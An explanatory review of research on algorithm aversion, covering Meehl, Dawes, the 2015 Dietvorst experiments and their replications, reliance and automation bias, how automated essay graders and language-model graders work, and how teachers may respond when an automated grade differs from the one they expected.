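# Algorithm aversion and how teachers respond when automated grading differs from what they expected

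## What are algorithm aversion and automated grading?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a person's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasting, such as predicting how well applicants will do on a degree course. Automated grading, the use of software to score student work, puts teachers in a similar position because they too have to decide what to do with a machine's judgment about something they can judge themselves.

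Suppose a teacher expects an essay to get 8 out of 10, but the system gives it 5. The teacher can accept the 5, reject it and record an 8, or choose a grade in between. The expectation gap is the difference between the grade (or comment) a teacher expected and the one the system gave, which is three points here. Researchers need a benchmark grade to tell who is right, because the gap only shows that the two grades differ. The benchmark is usually an answer key or a mark that several trained raters have agreed on. If it is 5, a teacher who records an 8 has rejected a correct grade, whereas accepting the 5 would be a mistake if the benchmark were 8.

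### What counts as an algorithm

"Algorithm" has a broader meaning in this literature than in everyday speech. Dietvorst and colleagues use it for any evidence-based formula or rule for making forecasts, with or without a computer. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a commuter who takes public transport unless Google Maps shows that a taxi would be more than 20 minutes faster. By that standard, a teacher who takes off one mark for every missing citation is following an algorithm. The term therefore covers any fixed rule or model that turns information into a judgment, including both an older essay-scoring program and a language model with a rubric.

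### Why rejecting algorithms looked costly

The idea that people make a mistake when they reject algorithms is based on a long series of comparisons, many of them about students, between human judgment and formal procedures. Grove and Meehl describe these two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person reviews the information and forms a judgment informally. In the mechanical method, an equation or other formal procedure combines the same sort of information.

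Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the early comparisons of statistical and human predictions in a 1954 book. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces passages in which Meehl counts 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them, and finds the statistical predictions "either approximately equal or superior" in all but one. Those results include many ties, so Meehl's conclusion was more careful than the usual later report that algorithms outperformed people in 20 studies.

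One of Meehl's cases resembles the teacher's situation. Fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour and with several test results available. An equation using only high-school rank and an aptitude test made significantly smaller errors on average. Counselors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation, which suggests that their adjustments did harm, though this result was only of borderline significance. But counselors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could consult the statistical table, so access to the formula still had some value.

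Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, pushed the argument further in 1979 by showing that the formula need not even be a good one. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The average rating of the admissions committee correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college managed .38. Simply putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them up, with equal weights, gave .48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact size of its deficit is shaky, but Dawes lists several other studies with the same pattern.)

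Dawes's explanation is that people, including experts, are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it. He cites a study of doctors who coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had coded did. Similarly, a linear model fitted to a judge's past decisions usually predicts better than the judge, because it applies the judge's own policy without day-to-day variation. In one study this held for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists.

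*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of human health and behavior. It found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The formula had no large advantage in more than half of them, so "algorithms beat people" again overstates the finding. The results are still a strong reason to take a formula's predictions seriously, particularly when the formula is inexpensive.

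It is less clear how much of this carries over to grading. The older studies mostly predicted later events, such as a student's grade average or a parole violation, so researchers could check the predictions against what happened. No later event shows what grade an essay deserved, and the benchmark is usually other people's marks. Dawes could find no study in which human judgment beat a formula when both used the same codable information, but a teacher reading an essay may notice much that the software doesn't code. The research from Meehl onwards therefore shows that a teacher's confidence is poor evidence against a formula, but determining whether a given grading system is more accurate than a given teacher requires separate evidence.

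### Aversion, appreciation and reliance

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" in two senses. In the narrow sense, people reject a more accurate algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes. In the broad sense, they prefer human judgment whether or not they have seen any mistakes. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen published definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, and one of them makes this distinction. The 2015 paper is partly the source of the confusion, since its opening definition is broad but its title and experiments concern what people do after seeing errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which it never claimed to find. According to *Algorithm aversion*, a reference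 entry from the German research institute bidt, the broad sense has since become the usual one and now includes biased attitudes as well as choices.

Researchers also disagree about what the person has to know. Filiz and colleagues reserve the term "algorithm aversion" for people who know that the algorithm is better and decline it anyway. In their experiment, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human expert 60%, and a success earned the participant €4. They counted every choice of the human expert as aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe note that other writers also use the term when nobody knows which is better, and even when people are better, in which case avoiding the algorithm seems sensible. A teacher looking at a surprising 5 will often have no success rates to compare. Without them, rejecting the 5 would not be algorithm aversion under Filiz and colleagues' definition, even if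 the 5 was correct.

Reliance describes whether a person accepts, adjusts or rejects an algorithm's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In grading, changing a correct grade is also under-reliance. Given a benchmark grade, these terms can describe a teacher's mistake without a theory about the teacher's motives.

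Older research on automation in cockpits and control rooms drew a similar line between misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, add a caution that matters here: reliance is often a question of degree. The teacher who expected an 8 and saw a 5 may well settle on 7. Psychologists measure such movement as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

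For this teacher, the weight is (7 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8), or one third. Ignoring the system would give 0, and adopting its grade would give 1. Logg and colleagues report that people usually move 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, although they would generally be more accurate if they gave it a weight of one half, by averaging their view with that of a single randomly chosen adviser. Whether the teacher moved too far depends on the benchmark. The teacher should have moved further if the essay deserved a 5, but not at all if it deserved an 8.

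Logg and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. The term compares two sources of advice and leaves open whether people use either one enough, so it isn't simply the opposite of aversion. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate that was off by one pound. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people, so they made too little use of it even when they thought it was an algorithm's.

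The usual term for too much acceptance is automation bias, which means accepting automated output without checking it enough to catch its errors. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, had already linked over-reliance to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The two ideas are close, but over-reliance is a result and automation bias is one way it happens. A teacher could also over-rely on a system after reading an essay carefully, if the system's comments persuaded them to accept an incorrect score of 5.

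Trust is an attitude toward a system, which is different from the act of relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the link between trust and reliance as non-linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A teacher with ninety essays to return by Monday can think poorly of the software and still accept its grades. Grimes and Warschauer (2010), in *Utility in a Fallible Tool*, found something similar in eight Californian middle schools, where many teachers considered the automated scores unreliable but the software still became an ordinary part of writing lessons. A survey in which teachers say they distrust automated grading is therefore weak evidence that they would overrule it.

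### How automated graders work

The older kind of automated grader is a statistical formula. Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher, built the first one in the 1960s, and Grimes and Warschauer describe how it worked. A developer starts with essays on one topic that English teachers have already scored. The software counts surface features in each, and a multiple regression finds the weights that bring the formula as close as possible to the teachers' scores:

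score = b₀ + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (average sentence length) + b₃ × (number of commas) + …

To score a new essay on the topic, the program counts the same features and applies the formula. Page knew that these features were crude stand-ins for quality. Later systems added estimates of grammatical correctness and word choice and compared an essay's vocabulary with that of essays human graders had already scored.

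This is nearly the same as Dawes's model of a judge, except that his models had an outside target, such as a student's later grades, while the essay scorer's target is the human scores. The scorer can apply the markers' policy more consistently than a tired marker would, but it has no independent measure of what the essay deserved, and it misses anything the markers noticed that its features don't capture. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) cites researchers at the testing company ETS who acknowledged in 2013 that such systems do not explicitly evaluate the soundness of reasoning, the strength of evidence or the accuracy of information. Students can also tailor their writing to the features, for example by using long words and frequent "however"s.

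A language model grades from instructions and examples instead of a fitted formula. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt they used for short answers in university courses in 2023 and 2024. It began with a brief instruction to grade, the full text of the question, and a rubric explaining what separates strong answers from weak ones. About ten randomly chosen student answers followed, each with the instructor's grade and comments, and the new answer came last. The model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, continued the pattern by producing a grade and comments for the new answer. The researchers used GPT-4, the most capable model available to them at the time. It has long since been superseded, but the method does not depend on it.

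A regression scorer takes more preparation than a language model. It needs a stock of marked essays for each topic, and Grimes and Warschauer note that scoring was less accurate when teachers wrote their own topics. The language model needed ten marked answers and a rubric, which an instructor can prepare in time for next week's quiz.

Most such systems also produce automated feedback, meaning comments written by software, with or without a score. In older products, this feedback could be generic. Criterion, the ETS product, tied its comments to specific places in the text, but its rival MY Access did so only for small errors. On larger matters, it gave the same advice on every eighth-grade persuasive essay that scored 3 for organization. A language model can respond to what the particular student wrote, which is more useful to the student and gives the teacher more to check, because a comment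 can misdescribe an essay even when the grade is right.

### Where the teacher stands

A teacher who looks over each grade before it counts is a reviewer, and one who can also change the grade is an adjuster. A teacher who can do neither is a recipient. Aull mentions placement tests such as WritePlacer, where an automated tool alone sets the writing score. Instructors who later teach those students can doubt a score but can't overrule it.

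Ordinary classroom software tends to mix these roles. In the cycle that Grimes and Warschauer describe for MY Access, the teacher assigns a topic, students submit essays, and the software scores them and suggests revisions, sometimes over several drafts. The teacher can then grade the essays and add comments, but this step is optional. By then the student has already seen the software's score of 5, so a teacher who wants to record an 8 has to contradict it. If the teacher does nothing, they have in effect accepted the 5.

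The instructors working with Heinrich and colleagues did most of their work beforehand, writing the rubric and marking the sample answers. The model's grades then went into the course website, where any student could request a human regrade, and students did so for 1.41% of answers. This rate is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy because the risk of a lower mark discouraged doubtful appeals, and nobody appealed a grade for being too high. Under this kind of arrangement, students will report some of the grades that are wrongly low, but wrongly high grades will stand unless the instructor happens to find them.

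## What did Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey find, and has it been reproduced?

Earlier writers had offered many reasons why people reject a formula that would serve them better, such as a wish for perfect forecasts or a feeling that formulas are dehumanizing, but had tested hardly any of them. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that experience plays a part, because people may be quite willing to use an algorithm they have never seen perform, then abandon it once they see it make a mistake. They tested this idea in five experiments with the same basic design, published in 2015.

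### The five experiments

In Study 1, 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of an admissions officer. They predicted how successful real MBA students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. Success was an equal mix of grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. Participants saw facts about each applicant, including test scores, work experience, and essay and interview quality. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data and told participants it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

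The experiment began with a practice stage that differed between four randomly assigned groups. One group watched the model forecast the success of 15 applicants and learned the true percentile after each forecast. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and also learned the true percentile each time. A third group made their own forecast for each applicant, then saw it next to the model's forecast and the true percentile. A control group skipped the practice, so they knew the model only from its description.

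Everyone then made ten forecasts, earning a dollar for each that came within 5 percentiles of the actual result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The choice covered all ten forecasts, so nobody could use the model for some applicants and their own judgment for others, or average the two. This choice is the main outcome measured in every study.

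The other four studies varied the design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of practice forecasts, and the researchers varied how they paid participants for accuracy. For Studies 3a and 3b, they recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to predict where a US state ranked in the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. Everyone outside the control group made ten practice forecasts, and all participants made only one paid forecast, worth up to a dollar. Study 3b was a larger repeat of 3a. Study 4 returned to the MBA applicants, but each participant chose between the model and a person who had taken part in Study 1, instead of between the model and themselves, after seeing exactly what that person had seen.

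| Study | Participants | Forecast | Human alternative to the model | Model's average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | MBA success (percentile) | The participant | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206, laboratory | MBA success (percentile) | The participant | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410, online | Air passengers (rank, 1 to 50) | The participant | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Air passengers (rank, 1 to 50) | The participant | 4.3 | 8.3 |
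| 4 | 354, laboratory | MBA success (percentile) | Another person | 22.0 | 26.6 |

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Its forecasts of MBA success correlated .53 with the real outcomes, compared with .16 for people's forecasts (1 would be a perfect match). For forecasts about air passengers, the correlations were .92 and .69. Participants in every group would therefore have earned more, on average, by choosing the model.

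The MBA model was still a poor forecaster in absolute terms. In Study 1, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. This means the model came within 5 percentiles of the truth fewer than two times in ten, so someone who watched 15 of its forecasts would typically have seen about a dozen misses. The airline model was much better, with about half the error of people's forecasts.

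### What people chose

Study 3b is the largest of the five studies. It is also the easiest to work through, because *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter in an online guide to replication, gives the number of people who made each choice.

| What participants saw in practice | Participants | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 145 | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 261 | 157 | 60% |
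| Only the model's forecasts | 253 | 111 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 106 | 42% |

Of the 528 people who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% chose the model, compared with 43% of the 508 who had. If seeing the forecasts made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a million.

Seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, but seeing their own errors did not make them more likely to, even though they missed by about eight ranks and the model by about four. Of those who had made practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, 51% chose the model, compared with 49% of those who had not, a difference well within chance (p = .58).

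The people who saw only the model's forecasts learned that it was imperfect but learned nothing about their own ability, so they could reasonably have hoped to do better. That doesn't explain the choices of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own. In Study 3b, about 90% of this group had seen the model beat them over the ten practice forecasts, as had 610 out of 741 across all five studies. The group was still among the least likely to choose the model.

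Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether the remaining 17%, who had not seen the model win, produced the whole effect by leaving them out. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, people who had seen the model win were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it. In Study 3a the difference pointed the same way but was not significant (p = .111). Study 3b repeated that experiment with two and a half times as many people and the difference was significant (p = .002), so the weaker result in 3a probably reflects its smaller sample.

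Study 2 had no group that was new to the model, so it cannot show a drop, but it does show that people's view of their own ability matters. Participants who earned a dollar for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5, were less likely to choose the model than people on the other payment schemes combined. They were about as confident in the model as the others but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale). A task that feels easy can therefore lead people to reject an algorithm without lowering their opinion of it.

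### What happened to their confidence

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how much confidence they had in each set of forecasts, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, the two groups that had not seen the model perform rated it 3.04 and 3.17 on average, and the two that had seen it rated it 2.49 and 2.63. Confidence in the model fell significantly in all four studies that compared the groups. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly only in Study 4, where the forecaster was another person rather than the participant.

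The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether the loss of confidence could account for the choices. This analysis estimates how much of the total effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case confidence. Seeing the model would lower people's confidence in it, which would make them less likely to bet on it. In all four studies, a significant part of the effect went through confidence in the model and no significant part went through confidence in the human.

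This evidence has a weakness because participants answered the confidence questions after choosing whether to bet on the model. Someone who has just bet against a model has a reason to rate it poorly, so the choice may have influenced the rating as well as the reverse. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so this problem doesn't cast doubt on the drop in the model's use, but it does cast doubt on lost confidence as the explanation.

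Confidence also explains only part of the result. In Study 3b, people who had seen the model were more confident in it than in themselves, at about 3.35 against 2.9, but most still bet on themselves. Most people who rated the two equally also chose the human. People apparently had to think the model was clearly better before they would rely on it, particularly after watching it make mistakes.

### What the experiments leave open

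Seeing the model make errors explains only part of people's reluctance to use it. In Study 3b, 226 of the 528 people who had never seen the model's forecasts turned it down, while 217 of the 508 who had seen them still chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that their studies must have missed other important causes. Participants' expectations of the model may be one.

Another limit is that participants in the 2015 studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas a teacher who expects an 8 and sees an automated grade of 5 can record a 7. The participants' choice was closer to a school's decision about whether to adopt a grading system than to a teacher's review of a single essay. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let people adjust the model's forecasts.

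The participants had little at stake and no professional experience of admitting students or forecasting air traffic. The laboratory samples averaged 21 to 24 years of age and could earn up to $10 for accuracy, and the online workers could earn up to $1. The effect could be larger or smaller among experienced teachers, and the experiments don't show which.

The most important limit for grading is that participants who watched the model before choosing also learned the right answer each time. When the model put a student at the 70th percentile and the true figure was the 45th, they knew it had made a mistake. A teacher who sees an unexpected 5 doesn't know whether the system is wrong. Teachers who treat an unexpected score as an error may lose confidence in the same way, even if the system was right. The 2015 studies don't establish whether disagreement alone reduces confidence. In the paid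 stage, participants saw the model's forecasts without the true answers and guessed each time whether the model's forecast or their own was closer. But they had already made their choice by then, and the paper does not discuss the guesses.

### Repeating the analysis and the experiment

Reproducing a published result means rerunning the analysis on the original data, which can reveal mistakes in the calculations. Replicating it means collecting new data, which can reveal that the result was a fluke or depended on the particular people who took part.

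*Reproducing the original findings* reproduces Study 3b from its public data file. Of the 1,440 people in the file, it excludes 217 who failed an attention check and 187 who left before making the main choice. The data from the remaining 1,036 give the same results as the paper for both the choices and the accuracy of the forecasts. The chapter also checks the whole paper with Statcheck, a program that tests whether an article's statistics are consistent with each other, and found no problems. The original calculations therefore appear sound, but rechecking them cannot show whether different people would behave the same way.

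In the original paper, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated Study 3a with new participants as Study 3b. They disclose that they had seen weaker results in some similar studies before 3a and wanted to make sure that 3a's result was not due to chance. The larger Study 3b confirmed the effect, but those weaker results are a reason to suspect that the published experiments make the effect look slightly more dependable than it is.

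Jung and Seiter published an independent replication in 2021, using the same airline task, data and model. *Replication report resources*, another chapter of the replication guide, describes it as the only published replication of Study 3b. The replication had 1,840 participants in eight groups, with 438 of them in the groups that repeated the original conditions. Of the people with no practice, 67% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had practiced and seen both sets of forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts were again worth more, an average of $0.49 against $0.27 for people's own.

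The drop was about 20 percentage points, compared with 13 points between the same two groups in Study 3b. Jung and Seiter suggest that algorithm aversion may have grown since the original study, but samples of this size could easily produce a seven-point difference by chance. The replication also left out the groups that saw only the model's performance or only their own, so it cannot separate the effect of the model's errors from the effect of practice in general, and Study 3b remains the better evidence on that point.

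The other six groups tested three possible remedies, each with and without practice. One was to give participants only 12 seconds to decide. Among those who had seen both sets of forecasts, almost 56% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% without the time limit. They were less confident in themselves, but their confidence in the algorithm had not changed. The evidence for this remedy is modest because the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes it easier for an increase to count as significant. Paying people a fixed amount and telling them to do their best made no significant difference, and neither did letting them choose which facts the algorithm would use. With all three remedies, people who had practiced were significantly less likely to choose the algorithm, which makes the basic result more convincing than a single comparison would.

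Time pressure made people more willing to use an algorithm that happened to be better than they were. If the algorithm had been worse, the same loss of self-confidence might have led them to accept more of its mistakes. A teacher grading against a deadline could be using an algorithm that grades better or worse than they do.

### How large the effect is

In Study 3b, seeing the model's forecasts lowered the share of people who chose it by 14.5 percentage points. Given the sample size, the true figure is probably between 8 and 21 points. This means that about one in seven of all participants would have used the model but declined it after seeing its forecasts. The effect is large enough to matter to an organization introducing an algorithm, but it is far from a general refusal to use one.

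The drop was larger in the MBA applicant task than in the airline task, where the model had a much greater advantage. Based on calculations from the published test statistics, people in Study 1 who saw both sets of forecasts were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it. The difference was 20 to 25 points in Study 4 and about 13 points in Study 3a, which used the airline task. People may respond to a model's quality when it is obvious enough, but the comparison can only suggest this because the tasks also differed in subject, payment and type of participant.

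Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that the standard experiment exaggerates algorithm aversion. Participants make their own forecast from raw data and then have to give it up to use the algorithm's. They may be reluctant to give up their own work, whatever the alternative is. They also know the reasons behind their own forecast but little about how the algorithm reached its result. On this view, some apparent algorithm aversion is attachment to one's own work or dislike of unexplained advice.

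To remove this problem, Kotzian and colleagues ran two experiments in which practitioners used two ready-made forecasts to produce a forecast for a superior. One of the ready-made forecasts came from a person, and the other came from either another person or an algorithm. The practitioners showed very little algorithm aversion in how they used them.

The 2015 studies partly test the same argument. Participants in Study 4 had no forecasts of their own to give up. They were more willing to choose the model than participants in Study 1, and seeing its errors seems to have put them off less. Both differences are consistent with ownership inflating the effect, although comparisons between separate experiments need caution. But seeing the errors still reduced the share who chose the model by 20 percentage points or more when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so ownership cannot be the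 whole explanation. Ownership is likely to matter more for a teacher who has read an essay and settled on an 8 than for one who sees the system's 5 before forming a view.

The firm result is fairly narrow. In forecasting tasks with a known answer, people who watch a model make mistakes become less likely to stake money on it, even when it does better than they do. Results from two tasks, several samples and an independent team support this. The evidence for a general dislike of algorithms is much weaker. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning its plan was recorded beforehand. It asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers.

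### What happens over repeated decisions

The original participants made one choice and had to keep it. Teachers who use a grading system see its output repeatedly, so it matters whether a loss of confidence in it lasts.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked participants to play the manager of a flood-protection organization. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the level of a river, saw an adviser's forecast, and could then revise their own. Half believed the adviser was an algorithm and the rest believed it was a human expert, although the advice was identical. The researchers made the advice in the first round badly wrong, so that following it cost 30% of the participant's starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

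The researchers expected the bad advice to reduce people's reliance on the algorithm more than their reliance on the expert. They measured reliance by the weight people gave each adviser's advice, which changed by almost the same amount for both advisers between the first and second rounds. From the second round to the last, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert's.

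These results come from only 87 people. The margin of error for the immediate reaction to bad advice is about ±0.27, while the average weight on advice in the whole experiment was only 0.36. The study could therefore have missed even a substantial difference between the two advisers. Leffrang and colleagues partly concede this when they say that a larger sample might have detected one. The later recovery is only just significant and depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods alongside each forecast, which may have helped them to see the first mistake as an exception. The study does not confirm algorithm aversion, but it is too small to be good evidence against it.

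Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, found a clearer change over time. They asked 143 students at a German university to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. In every round, a student could make the prediction or leave it to an algorithm, and each correct prediction earned 50 cents. The price depended on four published factors and a random element:

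price = 32A + B − 18C + 44D + random element

The algorithm applied this formula with the random element set to zero and compared the result with the previous price. It was right 70% of the time, and the students knew this. They also knew the formula, so they could have done the same calculation, but only five consistently did. Guesses based on the price chart were right about half the time. After each round, the students learned whether the price had risen, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

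The students left 25% of the predictions to the algorithm in the first five rounds and 51% in the last five. Most of the increase came in the first half of the experiment, and there was no significant change after round 20. Seventy-nine students used the algorithm more in the last five rounds than in the first five, 17 used it less and 47 used it equally often.

The students used the algorithm more as they went on, even though they saw it fail in about three rounds out of ten, while experience made participants in the 2015 studies less willing to use it. Most of the students, however, had started by rejecting the algorithm, before they had seen it fail. They also had an explicit success rate and a running comparison of earnings, whereas participants in the 2015 studies saw the forecasts and the true answer for one case at a time. A striking miss is easier to remember than the average of fifteen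 errors. Running totals spare people from having to keep that average in their heads, which may be why the students responded differently to experience. The experiment can't establish this, because every student got the same feedback.

The improvement was also limited. After 35 rounds of evidence that the algorithm would earn them more, the students still made almost half of the remaining predictions themselves. Teachers seldom get similar feedback, since they have no running total of how often the grading system was right and they were wrong.

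### Whether people forgive other people more

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded more broadly that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The five studies support this only indirectly. The human forecasters made larger errors than the model, so participants never compared identical mistakes. In four of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may be lenient with themselves. Confidence in the human fell only in Study 4, where the forecaster was a stranger, although participants did not become significantly less likely to choose the human.

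Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* reports an earlier experiment that compared computer and human advisers. Participants turned away from a computer adviser after an error, but their use of a human adviser fell by only about 5%. Leffrang and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

More recent evidence suggests that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, but that the size of the difference depends on which is presented as the usual method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described identical mistakes by people and algorithms to a total of 1,199 participants in two studies. In one study, either an admissions officer or an algorithm tried to identify 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16. Participants rated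 how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. When the scenario presented human officers as the college's usual method, the average rating was 5.01 for the algorithm and 4.23 for the officer. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60.

People judged the algorithm more harshly in both cases, but the gap shrank by more than half when the algorithm was the established choice. The participants were reacting to a story and had no money at stake, so their ratings don't show what they would rely on in practice. The ratings do suggest that part of the harsher judgment is a reaction to novelty. If so, teachers might become more tolerant of automated grading as it becomes ordinary, even if the grades don't improve.

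*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, summarizes four experiments on blatant mistakes, meaning errors that even people with little expertise can confidently recognize. These errors put participants off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task. In those two experiments, participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. A further experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, which the abstract doesn't name, and the results suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too.

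The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so its results deserve less weight than Study 3b or Jung and Seiter's replication. But they are consistent with Study 4, where seeing a stranger's errors lowered confidence in the stranger. They don't contradict the main 2015 finding that people avoided the algorithm after seeing it err, but they cast doubt on the idea that people would have excused a person for the same mistake.

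## Why does a visible mistake cost an algorithm more confidence than a person?

In some experiments, people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's, but other experiments show little difference. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the harsher judgment. People may expect an algorithm to be almost perfect, believe that it can't learn from a mistake, prefer whichever forecaster seems most likely to be exactly right, or distrust any method that isn't the usual one. More than one explanation could be true, and none shows whether losing confidence in the algorithm is unreasonable.

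### Expecting near-perfection

A teacher who expects grading software to make no mistakes will be surprised by the first one. The same teacher already expects a colleague to slip occasionally, so a colleague's mistake should change their opinion less.

In Study 3b, the larger of their two airline experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of the 50 states' ranks each forecaster would predict exactly, and how many ranks off the forecasts would be on average. The table compares the estimates of people who had no practice with those of people who had made ten practice forecasts and also seen the model's forecasts.

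| Estimate | Forecaster | People with no practice | People who saw both | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right, out of 50 | Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Exactly right, out of 50 | Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Average error, in ranks | Model | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Average error, in ranks | Participant | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People with no practice expected the model to get 30.4 ranks exactly right, five times as many as it did. They also greatly overestimated how many they would get right themselves. People who had seen both sets of forecasts gave estimates about half as high for each forecaster, but these were still much too high.

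The difference is clearer in their estimates of average error. These participants had the same feedback about both forecasters, and they estimated their own error almost exactly. But they overestimated the model's error by about 50%, guessing 6.5 ranks when it had missed by an average of 4.4 in the practice forecasts they watched. As with the confidence ratings, they answered after choosing which forecaster to bet on. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence in the paper that people learn differently from a model's errors than from their own.

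High expectations don't prove that disappointment caused the loss of confidence. In Study 3a, participants rated how the model had performed compared with their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The two groups that had watched it gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, so on average they didn't report disappointment. They may have forgotten how high their expectations had been, but the lack of reported disappointment still weakens this explanation.

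In Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it, even among those who thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. In that group, 55% of those who had seen the forecasts chose the model, compared with 63% of those who had not. This eight-point drop is only about half the size of the drop among all participants, which suggests that beliefs about perfection explain part of the effect. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because seeing the forecasts also changed who held that belief.

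The idea that people expect machines to be flawless is older than the 2015 paper. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments for the US Army in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. After recording each answer, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own answers.

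Dzindolet and colleagues found that people reported more trust in an automated aid than in a human one but were more likely to reject the automated aid's good advice. They explained this with a "perfect automation schema", the assumption that machines work without error. People who assume this start with high trust in a machine and lose that trust when it fails.

*Algorithm aversion? On the influence of advice accuracy on trust in algorithmic advice* (2022) tested whether a forecasting algorithm loses more trust than a person when its advice is less accurate. In the experiment, 389 participants at a German university forecast demand for a product, using advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a colleague. The advice was better than, about as good as, or worse than participants' typical forecasts. The researchers expected advice that was only about as good as participants'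 own forecasts to hurt the algorithm more than the colleague. Instead, participants reported similar trust in both, and in that condition they gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the colleague's.

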